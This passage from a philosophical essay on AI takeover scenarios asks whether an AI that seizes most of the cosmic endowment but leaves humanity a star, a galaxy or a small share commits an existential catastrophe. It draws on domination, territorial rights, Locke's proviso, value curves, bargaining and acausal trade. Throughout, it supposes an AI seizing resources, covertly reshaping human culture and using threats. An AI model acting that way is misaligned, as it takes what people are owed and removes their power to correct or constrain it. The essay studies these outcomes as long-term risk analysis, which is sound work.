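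Distance could offer still better protection. Ord estimates that the expansion of space will cut the Local Group off from the rest of the universe in about 150 billion years. If the AI gave humans all 55 galaxies in the group and withdrew all its machines, nothing it sent after that time could reach them. This domain would be only about three billionths of the cosmic endowment, but the expansion of space would protect it. A single star inside a galaxy that the AI controls could never be protected this way, however sincere the AI's promises.

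If an AI has all the power, no guarantee can fully remove its domination of humanity. A guarantee works only if people, a third party or the laws of physics could stop the AI, which would mean it didn't have all the power.

### Secure control at home

Pettit assumes that when one group dominates another, this matters because of how it affects the individuals in the weaker group. Philosophers who write about territory give groups a larger role. They ask what entitles a people to govern the place where it lives. In their books on the subject, Margaret Moore and Anna Stilz base much of the answer on collective self-determination.

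In *A Political Theory of Territory* (2015), Moore describes a people as a group whose members share a political identity, have a history of working together and are able to run common institutions. Such a group needs control over the place it legitimately occupies to direct its life together. Stilz, in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), starts from individuals, who build their plans around where they live and so have a claim to stay there. They also have an interest in living under institutions they can endorse as their own, rather than ones imposed by a foreign power, even one that governs well.

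Both books are about peoples on Earth. If we extend their ideas to the test case, closure looks far less serious than shaping. Under closure, the AI takes no land that anyone occupies, and people keep their homes, laws and parliaments. Shaping would also leave the parliaments in place, but people's approval of their institutions would no longer be fully their own, which would undermine what Stilz cares about.

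Self-determination on Earth doesn't usually require room to expand. South Africa surrounds Lesotho, and nobody thinks Lesotho lacks self-determination merely because it can't grow. But a small country needs to be safe from its neighbour. In January 1986 South Africa blockaded Lesotho, and that same month Lesotho's army overthrew its government. *The Domination of States* (2016) adopts Pettit's idea that whoever dominates a state also dominates its citizens. If so, an AI that could do to the government of humanity's domain what South Africa did to Lesotho's would dominate everyone who lived there, even if it never dealt with any of them directly.

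Humanity may also be too divided to count as one people in Moore's sense, since it has no common government and little history of acting together. The domain would more likely contain many peoples, some of whom might want to leave the others and start afresh. A solar system has room for many separate settlements, so closure wouldn't stop them. It would stop a people whose shared project was to travel to other stars, and that people would have a real complaint. On Earth, we would say that such a group's plans don't entitle it to somebody else's land. But the galaxies are empty, as far as anyone knows, so the strength of the complaint depends on who may claim land that nobody owns.

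### Claims to empty galaxies

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people come to own unowned things by working on them, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A man who takes a long drink from a river harms nobody, because a whole river is left.

Applied to space, this gives humanity no claim to particular galaxies it has never touched. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars comes to own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe, and the plot is the least absurd answer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over celestial bodies at all. What Locke does give humanity is a complaint against anyone who takes so much that the proviso fails. Whether it fails in the test case depends on how we read it:

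- If everyone must have enough, one star may satisfy the proviso, since its light would give everyone far more energy than they use today.
- If nobody may end up worse off than they would have been with the galaxies unclaimed, which is roughly Nozick's version, the answer depends on what people could have done with them. Those who would never have left the solar system lose little, but a civilisation that would have spread loses a great deal.
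- If everyone is entitled to an equal share, one star is far too little for billions of people when a single AI has all the others.

An AI might try to meet the equal-share standard by filling its stars with minds. If every star supported as many minds as the Sun does, humanity's equal share would be one star. This looks like a trick, because the AI would be justifying its taking of the galaxies with minds it created afterward.

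Locke's proviso also limits what humans may take. If humanity had taken all 20 billion galaxies, it would have left nothing for aliens who developed later, or for AIs that have claims of their own. For Pettit, basic liberties must be choices that everyone can exercise at once, so taking whatever you like can't be one of them. So humanity probably had a claim only to a fair part of the endowment, and the AI may have wronged people by taking that part, even if it didn't owe them everything.

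Whether the AI can own the galaxies it settles depends largely on whether it is a person or a tool. Locke thought that a master owns the turf his servant cuts. If the AI is like a servant or a machine, the galaxies belong to whoever it works for, and it is stealing if it keeps them. If it is a person, it can acquire property for itself. The servant argument doesn't favour humanity as a whole, because the AI's owner might be a single company. Everyone else would then need to invoke Locke's proviso against that company.

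### Three histories with the same ending

Comparing three hypothetical histories, which none of these philosophers does, can help separate the complaints. In each, humans end up with one star, live well there and run their own affairs. In the first, they freely agree to keep only that star. In the second, they discover that older alien civilisations own all the others. In the third, an AI that humans built seizes everything else.

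| History | Does anyone take what humans had a claim to? | Could anyone interfere at will? | What happens to humanity's prospects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans freely agree to keep one star | No | Only if someone stronger holds the rest | Humans give up the rest by choice |
| Older aliens already own the rest | No, if they settled it fairly | Yes, if they are much stronger | Humans never had a chance of getting more |
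| An AI seizes the rest | Yes, on most readings of Locke | Yes | Humans lose whatever chance they had |

Many people would probably call only the AI's seizure a catastrophe. The share is the same in every case, so its size can't be the whole reason. The obvious explanation is that they object to the seizure itself.

But the AI's seizure is also the only history in which humans lose prospects against their will. To tell these explanations apart, suppose that no AI takes over, but the expansion of space suddenly speeds up and puts every other star out of reach. Nobody has taken anything. On Pettit's account nobody is dominated either, since natural obstacles limit what people can do but don't subject them to another's will. Anyone who objected only to the taking should not object to this. Yet many who had hoped for a future among the stars would surely think it a terrible loss. For them, the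 size of humanity's share matters too, at least when they had a real prospect of more.

Humans who agree to give an AI the galaxies may not be doing so freely. Wood argues that a bargain between unequal parties is fair only if the weaker one has a decent alternative. If humans sign away the galaxies because the AI would otherwise take them, the agreement amounts to seizure. Even a fair agreement binds people born later, who never consented to it. They could reverse a decision to leave the other stars empty, but not a decision to give those stars to a powerful AI. In that case they would be as much at the AI's mercy as if it had stolen the stars.

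The aliens are awkward for Pettit's theory because, if they can interfere in human affairs at will, they dominate humanity as completely as the AI does, even though they have done nothing wrong. Luck thinks it would be suspect to wish that a wise and benevolent alien civilisation didn't exist. Someone who is relaxed about the aliens but horrified by an equally powerful AI must either object to something other than domination or trust the aliens more. People do have a reason to distrust the AI, since it has already taken what it wanted once.

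These judgements all change if we add shaping. If the aliens secretly rewrote human culture, few people would care that they had acquired their galaxies fairly. A free agreement to keep one star would be little comfort if the AI had first made people want to sign it. Shaping without consent seems bad however it began, unlike closure, which seems better or worse depending heavily on how it came about.

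A total utilitarian may reply that two histories with equal wellbeing are equally good, and that we react to them differently only because people notice theft more readily than missing galaxies. Comparing the histories helps show what people object to, but it can't prove that they are right to object.

### Whether most people have any control to lose

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that nearly everyone is already disempowered. A typical person can't affect the economy, and someone similar would replace them if they left their job. Their vote almost never decides an election. They don't influence which technologies scientists develop or how the culture changes, and even their own children may grow up to reject their values. Most people are reasonably happy anyway. Millidge asks why it should matter to them whether the distant decision-makers are humans or AIs, especially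 if the AIs govern better.

He compares humanity with the old aristocracy, whose descendants have lost their political power but live better than their ancestors did because of modern medicine and technology.

This is a strong objection to the idea that every individual would lose a great deal of influence. But millions of votes together can remove a government, even though a single vote almost never changes the result. After a takeover, people in the domain couldn't remove the AI even if they all agreed. They would have lost this collective power entirely, although each person's share of it was tiny.

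People also have protection that doesn't depend on their personal influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even brutal regimes have depended on human labour, which has limited how badly they could treat people and still survive. An AI that has taken over needs nothing from anyone in the domain. (The domain's own government would still need its citizens, unless it handed all their work to machines too.)

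Pettit would add that freedom doesn't require influence over the world. A person who has never affected an election can still have rights that neither their neighbours nor the government may violate with impunity. The aristocrats' descendants lost their privileges but became citizens protected by law. People in the domain would have no such protection, because no law would bind the AI. Many people today also live at the mercy of an employer, a husband or a dictator, but Pettit regards this as a wrong to put right, not as evidence that such power is harmless.

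Millidge's objection is much more convincing against closure. He observes that hardly anyone wants to control the universe, and he is surely right that most people find meaning in their families, friends, work and hobbies. Kulveit and colleagues would still call it an enormous loss of human potential if people lived comfortably but could no longer direct most of the world's resources. But someone who never hoped to have a say over distant galaxies could reasonably reply that they had lost very little, provided the AI left their own world alone.

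## How much turns on the fraction

Someone who never wanted the galaxies might be content with Earth, while a total utilitarian might think losing even half of them was terrible. If an AI gradually raised its offer from one planet to half of everything, these two people would stop calling the outcome a catastrophe at very different points.

### Where each verdict changes

The table shows whether each domain would be an existential catastrophe, using the two thresholds that Greaves thinks reasonable. "Yes" means humanity loses more than 90% of the value at stake, "No" means it loses 50% or less, and "Arguable" means a loss in between. Losses are measured against a future in which humans keep everything and use it equally well. The two self-determination rows are about control instead of value, so their verdicts are looser.

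| View | One planet | One star | One galaxy | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, and the AI's part is worthless | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Linear, and the AI's part is worth a quarter as much per galaxy | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Linear, and the AI's part is as good as humanity's | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Logarithmic, counting only what humans do | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
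| Bounded, with half the value from one star | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Person-affecting, if long and healthy lives are enough | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Self-determination, if governing one's own home is enough | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Self-determination, if nobody else may be able to interfere at will | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No |

In the top row, the verdict changes only when humans hold a sizeable part of the universe. Keeping a 10% share loses exactly 90% of the value, and keeping a 50% share loses exactly half, so each loss equals a threshold without exceeding it. Expanding humanity's domain from a planet to a galaxy makes it about 10²¹ times larger but does not change the verdict.

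Christiano guesses that the AI's galaxies would be worth a quarter as much as they would have been under human control. If he is right, the loss is at most 75% of the potential value, and it falls to 50% if humans keep a third of the galaxies. If the AI uses its galaxies as well as humans would have, no value is lost, so even a very small human share would not be a catastrophe.

On the logarithmic curve, humans have a tenth of the value once they hold about 160 stars, and half of it once they hold about 100 billion, a fifth of the stars in an average galaxy. Both points fall between two columns of the table, so the verdict seems to jump from "Yes" to "No".

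The bounded curve makes one planet look almost worthless because it measures resources in stars, and Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. But that fraction is ample for a hundred billion people, so if the curve measured happy lives instead of energy, a planet might be rated nearly as high as a star for as long as it stayed habitable.

On the person-affecting row, a planet already provides enough for everyone alive to have a long life, so a larger share can't improve the verdict. The verdict could change if the AI killed some of them. The top row is a better guide for people who would have kept growing until they could use whole galaxies.

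The last row changes twice. People who have only a planet depend on sunlight that the AI could cut off, whereas people who hold a star might be able to defend it. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a star system might hold out against a much richer attacker for several reasons: the distances are enormous, targets are hard to hit across light years, and defenders can surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. All this assumes that the AI lets people build defences. With half the endowment, humans would be roughly as rich as the AI, but they would also need allies or machines as capable as it is.

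The verdict in every row is the same whether an AI leaves humanity one galaxy or 1% of them, a difference of 200 million galaxies.

The table also assumes that people would use a small share exactly as well as a large one. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be. If he is right, people who kept 10% of the endowment and used it ideally would do at least as well as a humanity that kept everything and used it as well as he expects. Confinement wouldn't make people wiser, but how well they use a large domain can matter as much as its share of the endowment.

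### One galaxy more or less

If losing more than 90% of an endowment of 20 billion galaxies is a catastrophe, then keeping two billion is not a catastrophe but keeping 1,999,999,999 is. It is hard to believe that one galaxy makes such a difference. This is the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing a single grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains clearly does.

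People who need a definite threshold have to choose one. The prediction market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* counts an outcome as "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the best attainable value and existing people don't die or suffer any other awful fate. A reader who expected 0.00002% to feel great asked why 20% was okay and 0.00002% was not, and the definition's author called the 20% figure arbitrary and personal. By Ord's count, 0.00002% of the endowment is about 4,000 galaxies.

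Another participant answered that both figures feel infinite today, but that people with the smaller one would mind learning that they could have had a million times more. A third felt that the gap between extinction and a millionth of the endowment was bigger than the gap between a millionth and a fifth. The logarithmic curve fits that feeling quite well, since the step from nothing to a millionth accounts for 73% of the total value and the step from a millionth to a fifth accounts for 24%.

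*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* suggests reserving "existential catastrophe" for the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential and calling smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes". "Vast majority" is as vague as "drastic", but the definition is still useful because it clearly excludes a loss of 30%.

The label does more harm when people use it to decide what to work on. Suppose one project would raise humanity's share from 9% to 11%, and another would raise it from 11% to 90%. If the line is at 10%, only the smaller project prevents an existential catastrophe, although the larger one would secure about forty times as many galaxies. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues more generally that terms that began as rules of thumb now discourage people from calculating expected value.

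*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which minimizing the risk of existential catastrophe is the wrong choice. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% worse for as long as it lasted. Anyone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophe would choose the government. But if a future with neither the government nor extinction is worth 100, choosing the government has an expected value of 95, while taking the risk has an expected value of 99.

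The paper therefore proposes a broader category of "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If value is linear in resources and humanity could otherwise expect to get all of them, 0.1% is 20 million galaxies. The 0.1% threshold is arbitrary too, but less depends on it, because it only determines which events deserve attention, and people can then compare the sizes of the losses.

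Replacing the label with a number has its own drawbacks. A percentage hides the differences between small domains, because the loss rounds to 100.00% of the endowment whether humanity keeps a planet, a star or the Milky Way. A power of ten would be more informative. A number also requires a value curve, and people who disagree about the curve may still agree that extinction or permanent tyranny should be prevented.

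The number may also not show whether a loss is permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. By 2200 the sadist and the victims are dead, and life has returned to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction, but humanity still has its future and can prevent this from happening again. People in a protected domain, by contrast, have no later chance to gain the galaxies.

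It seems best to keep both the label "existential catastrophe" and the fraction. Doctors say that a patient has a fever, although there is no exact temperature at which a fever begins, and they also record the reading. Someone who calls it an existential catastrophe for humanity to keep only a small share could likewise state the share, how they think value depends on it, and what they assume the AI does with the rest.

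### A certain share or a chance of everything

Suppose an AI that hasn't quite won offers humans a guaranteed 1% of the endowment. If they refuse and fight, they have a 30% chance of keeping everything and will otherwise go extinct. On the three curves, extinction is worth 0 and keeping everything is worth 1. The last row assumes that everyone who survives gets the 1,400 years that Bostrom's medicine would allow.

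| How we measure the outcome | Guaranteed 1% | 30% chance of everything | Chance of everything that would match the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1% |
| Logarithmic value | 0.91 | 0.30 | 91% |
| Bounded value | Almost 1 | 0.30 | Almost 100% |
| Expected years for each person alive today | 1,400 | 420 | 100% |

Fighting is thirty times better than accepting on the linear view, but accepting is three times better on the logarithmic view. People who hold these different views can therefore agree on every fact about the AI and the galaxies and still give opposite advice.

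The advice also depends on what happens to people who fight and lose. If the AI would leave them one star instead of killing them, the gamble's value stays at 0.30 on the linear view but rises to 0.65 on the bounded view. The change is greatest for people alive today who only want long lives. They would get 1,400 years whether they accepted, won or lost (assuming nobody died in the fighting), so they would have no reason to accept the offer. An AI known to spare the opponents it defeats may therefore find it harder to get people to settle.

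The choice of curve also affects whether a takeover counts as a gain when humanity's odds were already poor. Suppose humanity had a 1% chance of keeping all cosmic resources and would otherwise have died out. A takeover that guaranteed humanity 1% of those resources would leave the expected value at 0.01 on the linear view but raise it to 0.91 on the logarithmic one.

### Why one division can satisfy several views

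People who disagree about how quickly the value of extra resources levels off can often share them with very little sacrifice. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more wellbeing out of resources than humans can. For example, a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a person, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. It might also use much less energy, and feel pleasures as intense as our worst pains.

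They compare three policies:

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | How good it is on the total view | How good it is for ordinary human purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | None | Far below the best | The best |
| B | None | 100% | The best | A disaster |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of the best | Perhaps more than 90% of the best |

Policy C gives up almost nothing by either standard. Humanity would still have two million galaxies by Ord's count, and a far smaller share could be enough for people who want no more than a single star could provide.

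Forethought describes a similar division between two groups. One group thinks a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, so it takes the Milky Way. The other group, total utilitarians, takes every other galaxy. Each group ends up with a future it considers close to the best possible.

Policy C is good on the total view because flourishing minds fill the 99.99% that humans don't get. A protected domain with the same proportions could still be a disaster. If an AI leaves humans 0.01% and fills the rest with unfeeling machinery, people who want a good human society still get nearly everything they hoped for, but total utilitarians get one part in ten thousand.

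Sharing is much harder when two groups each want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, because whatever one gains the other loses. They can do better only if the same resources can serve both purposes. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise. But Forethought doubts that such combinations would often come close to what each side considers ideal. Groups with very similar values can even be the worst partners. People who want to fill the universe with worship of rival gods, for example, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

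### How bargains fail

Any real trade with the AI would have to happen while humans could still refuse it something. Superintelligent advisers might help then, since Forethought expects them to find deals that people would overlook and to make contracts that nobody could break.

But the outcome would depend on who took part. If a handful of people controlled the negotiations, they might not represent the moral views that most deserved a share. If everyone voted, a majority might ban something that a minority valued enormously, even if allowing it would take only a few distant galaxies.

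The share humanity would accept also depends on when it bargains. Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Imagine someone who wants a safe and comfortable home above all, and after that as many galaxies as possible. If they bargain while poor, the home alone gives them most of what they want. If they bargain once they are rich, they already have the home, and only galaxies will satisfy them. Humans might therefore gladly accept a small share during a crisis and regret it after a century of comfort.

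Threats could do the most damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over his resources. Either outcome is bad by Bob's values. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their share to people with worse values.

Forethought argues that even a small proportion of carried-out threats would probably keep the future from being mostly great on most of the views it considers. The main exception is a bounded view that uses joint summing and doesn't weigh bad things very heavily. If people could reliably prevent threats, compromise would achieve most of what is valuable on every bounded view in the comparison, but not on the linear views. A protected domain might be especially vulnerable to threats, because everything valued by anyone who cared intensely about humanity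 would be in one small place. The AI or one of its rivals could hold the domain hostage.

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to make one last. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly and soon vastly outnumber humans. If everyone had one vote, digital minds could vote to take the human share. An equal basic income for everyone might fall below what a human body needs to survive. Anyone applying the total view without exceptions would approve of giving the human share to digital minds, since they would produce more wellbeing from the same resources.

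Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the arrangement. They defend the human share by comparing humans to other minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also worry that designing minds to consent may be unacceptable, since many people would object to genetically engineering children to accept their parents' property rights.

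### A small weight for everyone's values

Some writers on LessWrong have suggested a form of acausal trade in which AIs with different goals give one another's values a small weight. If humanity has a 1% chance of aligning its AI, for example, a misaligned AI might give human values a weight of 1% in return for most of the universe in the cases where humans succeed. Humanity would then receive a small share of the universe in every case, instead of all of it in one case out of a hundred.

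A weight of 1% doesn't necessarily mean 1% of the galaxies. Suppose the AI's own value is linear, and it maximises

0.99 × (1 − *f*) + 0.01 × V(*f*)

where *f* is the share it leaves to humans and V(*f*) is what that share is worth to them, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The AI keeps adding to the human share until the next star would do more for its own goals than for V.

| How humans value resources | Share the AI leaves them | Value they get |
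|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 0.02%, or about 4 million galaxies | 83% |
| Bounded, with half the value from one star | About 66 stars | Almost 100% |

If humans value every galaxy equally, the AI never has a reason to give them one, because its own use of the galaxy counts for 99 times as much. If their wants are easy to satisfy, it gives them nearly everything they want and gives up almost nothing. The size of the share is therefore a poor guide to how much the AI cares about humans, since the AI gives human values the same weight in every row.

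An AI with linear values would gain nothing by joining the proposed deal, because it would be indifferent between getting 99% of the galaxies for certain and having a 99% chance of getting them all. It might join if it, too, valued extra galaxies less the more it had, or if successful humans could give it something that it couldn't produce as efficiently itself. It would also have to believe that humans would have kept their side of the deal, which no court could enforce because the two parties would never coexist.

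### Being unsure which view is right

Most people who think about these questions aren't certain of any one view. Suppose you give 50% probability each to the linear view and the bounded view on which one star provides half of the value. For simplicity, assume that the AI's part is worthless. How bad is it if humans keep only one star?

An obvious method is to set extinction at 0 and the best possible future at 1 on both views, then average the two values for a given outcome. One star is worth 10⁻²² on the linear view and 0.5 on the bounded one, so the average is 0.25. Humanity has lost three quarters of the value, which counts as "Arguable" in the first table.

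But this assumes that both views have the same amount at stake. We could just as well assume that they agree about the value of the first star. If that star is worth 1 on both views, the whole endowment is worth 10²² on the linear view and 2 on the bounded view. The endowment's average value is then 5 × 10²¹, and one star is only 2 × 10⁻²² of that. The same person, with the same doubts, would now conclude that keeping only one star loses almost all the value. To bring the loss below 90%, they would have to give the linear view a probability of less than about one in 10²¹.

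Each method has an awkward consequence. Forethought objects to the first because its results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about options of a fixed size, such as saving one planet. It would be very strange if a discovery about distant galaxies made a moral view irrelevant.

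The other method lets the most extreme view determine the result. If a linear view can outweigh a bounded one even when the odds against the linear view are a billion to one, a still more extreme view can outweigh it in turn. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes this objection to similar comparisons and adds that the expected value may be infinite.

A compromise is to scale each view so that its values vary by the same amount across a wide range of outcomes, which gives no view higher stakes overall. Forethought tests this and the other approaches on a choice between two plans:

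| Plan | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The safe plan will probably leave humans with a small and lovely society, so it is a fair stand-in for the test case. Forethought gives equal credence to a linear view and two bounded views, including one on which the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good.

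If the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size under all three views, the safe plan scores about 0.53. The ambitious plan scores about −330, far worse than extinction, because it has a 10% chance of the worst future. If values vary equally under each view, the two plans score very close to each other, with the safe one slightly ahead. If we compare the views in pairs, matching them wherever they seem to agree, the ambitious plan is far better.

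Forethought finds the last two approaches more plausible, and both give the linear view more weight in choices among good futures than the simple average does. This suggests that someone unsure should value one star at less than 0.25 of the best future. But Forethought also mentions the reply that supporters of the linear view, if they didn't know what the universe was like, would want their view to have most influence in worlds where far more value was possible, perhaps an infinite amount. They might accept very little influence in ours.

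People who can still choose how to divide the universe can avoid much of this difficulty. Policy C comes close to the best on both views, so it looks good however we compare their scales. Shulman and Bostrom think it most plausible that someone who is uncertain should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if that person believes digital minds would probably make better use of them. The difficulty returns if humans have a single star surrounded by lifeless machinery. That outcome is half as good as the best possible outcome on one view and almost worthless on the other, so we can't give it a single rating without deciding how to compare the two views.
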